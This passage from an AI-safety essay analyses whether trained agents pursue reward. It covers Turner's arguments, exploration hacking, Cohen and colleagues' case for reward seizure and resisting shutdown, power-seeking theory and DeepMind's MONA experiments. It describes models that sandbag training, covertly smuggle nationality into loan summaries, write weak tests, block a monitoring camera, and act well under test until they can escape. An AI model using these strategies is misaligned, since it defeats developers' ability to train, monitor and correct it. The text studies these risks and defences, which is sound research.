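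Language models complicate the argument further, and Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed them. Their pretraining text describes rewards and graders, so their reasoning may take the grader into account early in reinforcement learning. Training can then strengthen that reasoning whenever it helps. o3's growing preference for its grader is consistent with this process starting without the kind of accident that the trash-collecting AI needed.

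### Does AlphaZero pursue its reward?

The reply that planners are different came up repeatedly in later discussions. In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post about how an AI system might come to pursue goals beyond its training episode, a critic of Turner argues that AlphaZero plans towards winning whatever process trained it. The program searches a simulation of Go and scores finished games by who won, and it would still do this if an evolutionary algorithm had set its parameters.

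Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from searching directly for reward, but he denies that AlphaZero is such a system. Most of its simulations stop before the game is over, at a position whose value is estimated by a learned network. That network may have learned to score positions by something that merely correlated with winning.

The exchange continued under a later post by Turner, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). One commenter replies that a long enough search corrects the network's errors, so the program stops capturing pieces if doing so no longer leads to victory. Another commenter describes programs like AlphaGo as hybrids, in which the search maximises reward directly and the networks supply quick approximations.

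Both sides can find support in these programs' behaviour. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice shows that it doesn't simply pursue material. But KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack show that a search of practical length can fail to correct a serious error in the value network. A commenter on *Non-myopia stories* cites the attacks on Go programs to question whether training would favour agents that choose actions by predicted value. Turner's critic answers that agents without a model tend to be even more vulnerable to such attacks.

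The disagreement about AlphaZero matters little to whether planning helps discover instrumental strategies. A program that plans towards a learned estimate of winning will still give up a queen for an attack. Similarly, an AI that plans for clean streets could find uses for money, spare parts and a way to avoid being switched off. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in a footnote to it that the AI would probably seek control of the reward button to keep anyone from changing its values, which he classes as seeking power, not reward. So a planner could have a reason to take over the button even if Turner is right about what agents pursue.

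Training without a model can also produce a planner. Suppose a network learns by policy gradient which of two levers gives a reward, and the levers then swap. A network that receives no record of past rewards keeps pulling the old lever until further training changes its behavior. A network that sees its recent rewards, and met many such swaps in training, can learn to switch after a few failures without further training. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* concludes that if training to increase reward leads agents to learn algorithms, those algorithms will try to increase reward too. The lever example supports a weaker claim, that they can do so where adapting to reward was useful in training.

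This matters for reasoning models, which learn by policy gradient but can plan in their reasoning traces. In the same discussion, someone asked Turner about training AI systems with long chains of reasoning on a wide range of tasks, scored by outcome, until they learned to pursue specific outcomes in many circumstances. He agreed this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency, possibly of broad scope, but he did not think it obvious that disaster would follow.

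### How foresight can narrow exploration

A planner may also avoid exploring because it foresees how the experience would change it. In Turner's essay, an intelligent AI that cares about putting trash away predicts that pressing its reward button would make it care about the button instead. It doesn't press the button because it foresees that trash would then pile up. People avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. An agent without foresight could press the button by accident, receive the update and then press it more often. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict the effect of pressing it.

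In this case planning makes a reward exploit less likely, which counts against the simple version of the four-step argument. But planning protects the agent only if it already cares about the task, understands that training would change what it cares about, and can recognise the dangerous experience in advance. Recognising it is plausible when the danger is a single button that hands over control of the reward. It is much less plausible when a checker is slightly wrong in many ordinary tasks, because there is no single experience to avoid.

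The same foresight can work against the developers. *Non-myopia stories* describes "exploration hacking", in which an agent avoids behaviour that training would reward, so that training cannot reinforce it. Suppose developers reward a model for reporting its own mistakes. If the model would report a mistake in 5 per cent of attempts, about a third of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one report for GRPO to reinforce. But if the model deliberately never reports a mistake, every group scores zero and GRPO has no reports to reinforce.

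In exploration hacking, an agent takes advantage of the exploration limit of policy-gradient learning by avoiding actions that training would otherwise reinforce. This is an instrumental strategy, since the agent gives up reward now to keep its goals for later. The agent only has to avoid certain actions, so it doesn't need to find a long sequence of unlikely ones. The strategy is hard to find because the reasoning behind it requires the agent to understand its own training and care about what happens afterwards.

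### Why a planner might take over its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that plans for reward and has to learn what its reward depends on. They argue that such an agent can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal refers to. If people send a high reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

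In one thought experiment, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera records the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Every observation so far fits two hypotheses: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera records. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

An agent that learned by trial and error might never run this test, but a planner can see that it is informative before trying anything similar. Suppose the planner normally earns 0.8 per step, gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent, and would lose one step's reward by running the test. If the hypothesis is true, the planner gains 0.2 on every later step. The expected gain is therefore 0.002 per step, so the test is worth running if more than about 400 steps remain. With a longer horizon,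 the test is worth running even if the hypothesis is less likely.

After the test, the best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Someone might remove the paper or switch the agent off, and another precaution would always make the reward a little safer, such as securing more energy or keeping people away. The agent's interests then conflict with those of everyone else who needs the same resources. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne base this conclusion on six assumptions.

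1. The agent can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can.
2. When it is uncertain, it understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the difference between the hypotheses costs little, whichever one is true.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, the agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
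6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker ones in any contest that it is possible to win.

The assumption about bias is the easiest to dispute for a language model. Human text contains many cases where a score stands for something else, and a model trained on it may strongly favour the intended reading. In the example, a 1 per cent doubt was enough to justify the test, so only a very strong bias would rule it out. But a biased agent that also has a short horizon might never find the test worthwhile.

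Cohen and his co-authors assume that the agent already has a goal and that reward is evidence about it, which a good planner will interpret as well as it can. Turner disputes this assumption because he thinks reward changes the agent, and the resulting goal may have nothing to do with reward. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a perfect reward maximiser, would seize its reward, but he doesn't think real training leads towards anything like AIXI. The conclusion that Cohen and his co-authors reach is strongest for systems whose designers build in planning for reward. For systems that learn to plan during training, it depends on what goals the training produces, which is an empirical question.

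The argument also assumes a very capable agent. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says that by "sufficiently advanced" he means an AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. He doesn't expect merely human-level AI to threaten humanity's existence, except by helping to build more advanced systems. An agent needs much less capability to intervene in its reward on a smaller scale, since it can change its score by editing one file without having to overpower anyone.

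In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a goal better over a long period. They argue that safety tests won't work on a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. If a test gives the agent a real chance to escape human control, the test is dangerous. If it doesn't, the agent may recognise this and behave well until it gets such a chance. They therefore propose that governments prevent developers from building such agents.

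On this account, it makes sense to regulate the length of the horizon, since it determines whether the ten unrewarded steps or the test with the piece of paper are worth taking. The definition is harder to apply to a reasoning model. A developer may train the model only on short tasks with right and wrong answers, and never design it to plan over months, yet the model may be able to write and follow such a plan when asked.

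### Exploration in a theory of power-seeking

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) connect exploration with instrumental behaviour more directly in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing its settings, such as which object earns the reward, can redirect it to many different outcomes. Suppose each setting that favours a set of outcomes A can be rearranged into at least n different settings that favour another set B, with no overlap between the rearrangements of different settings. Then at least n times as many settings favour B as A, even if the procedure isn't optimal.

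They apply the result to Montezuma's Revenge, where most of the objects an agent could be rewarded for lie outside the first room. Suppose one such object is in the first room and 20 are in the rest of the temple, and a designer puts the reward on one of the 21. A learner that explores thoroughly leaves the first room in 20 of the 21 cases. In all 20, it has to stay alive and keep its options open, and both of these are simple instrumental strategies.

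A learner that never gets out of the first room cannot be redirected in this way. It never finds a reward placed elsewhere in the temple, so it has no tendency to leave. If it can reach five of the 20 objects, it leaves only when the reward is on one of those five. Better exploration therefore increases both the agent's usefulness and its tendency to seek power.

A planner with an accurate model of the temple would leave the room in all 20 cases without ever having been outside, so the theory supports the four-step argument. But the theory's conclusion is about what proportion of possible settings favour leaving, and developers don't choose rewards at random. They could choose one of the few settings that favour staying. Leaving a room in a video game is also very different from acquiring power over people, even if the same mathematics describes both.

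### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a remedy, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), that changes what training can reinforce without changing exploration. Filan (2025), in a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, describes its target as multi-step reward hacking.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the weight on the action at step t includes the rewards of all later steps:

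rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA cuts off the later rewards and adds the approval of an overseer:

rₜ + approvalₜ

The overseer, a person or another model, judges how useful the action is likely to be later, without waiting to see the outcome. The foresight in training therefore comes from the overseer, and the agent learns to take actions that the overseer expects to be useful.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which passes weak tests 90 per cent of the time and thorough tests 50 per cent of the time. Ordinary training uses the final score to reward both steps, so it reinforces weak tests. Under MONA, the final score affects only the writing of the program. If the overseer scores weak tests at 0.2 and thorough tests at 0.8, training reinforces thorough tests. The overseer can give these scores without realising that weak tests are part of an exploit,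 as long as it sees no good reason for them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings, starting with this programming task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its score rose while the real quality of its programs got worse. The model did not learn this exploit with MONA.

In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary, which was meant to omit the applicant's nationality. The reward favoured decisions that took nationality into account, so the model could increase its reward by covertly including it in the summary. It learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA.

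In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole. Each box earned a reward, but a camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. The agent trained in the ordinary way learned a simple instrumental strategy, blocking the camera first so that it could push in more boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In all three settings, MONA's agents earned less of the measured reward but did better at the intended task. In a task without an exploit, ordinary training could do better, because it can discover useful plans that no overseer would have expected, whereas MONA can reinforce a preparatory step only if the overseer sees how it helps. AlphaGo's move 37 went against conventional teaching, so an overseer who relied on that teaching would probably have rated it poorly. MONA therefore loses the most performance where search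 has been most impressive, and a developer can reduce that loss only by finding an overseer with better foresight.

### Can MONA restrain a model that already plans?

During training, MONA removes the reward that an early step would receive from a later success, but it doesn't remove the model's ability to look ahead. A language model can write a whole plan in its reasoning trace for a single step, predict what the overseer will approve and choose its action accordingly. If an exploit fits within that step, such as altering a score with one command, the reward for the step reinforces it just as ordinary training would.

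Training on human approval may also lead a model to plan for the long term. *Non-myopia stories*, which credits the point to Richard Ngo, gives the example of an AI that adds one feature to a program in each training episode. A person scores each feature by guessing how many new users it will attract. The AI can score well by learning to simulate a feature's release and count the resulting new users. Training would then produce a system that plans for growth far beyond the episode, although every reward came at the end of a single step.

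Such an AI would still gain nothing in training from a plan whose value the overseer couldn't see, so MONA would not reinforce a secret plan to gain more users. But the AI's learned ability to predict the real effects of its actions could generalise dangerously. The AI might pursue those effects when the overseer's approval no longer depends on them, or when it notices that the overseer has predicted them wrongly.

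A model may already have learned instrumental strategies from text or earlier training before it is trained with MONA. If such a strategy begins with a step that the overseer dislikes, MONA will make that step rarer. But if the first steps look harmless, such as saving a password or asking for more computing time, the overseer may approve of them for ordinary reasons. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training creates a multi-step exploit. To test whether MONA can also remove one, researchers would have to start with a model that already plans such an exploit in its reasoning, train it with MONA and then give it tasks without the overseer.
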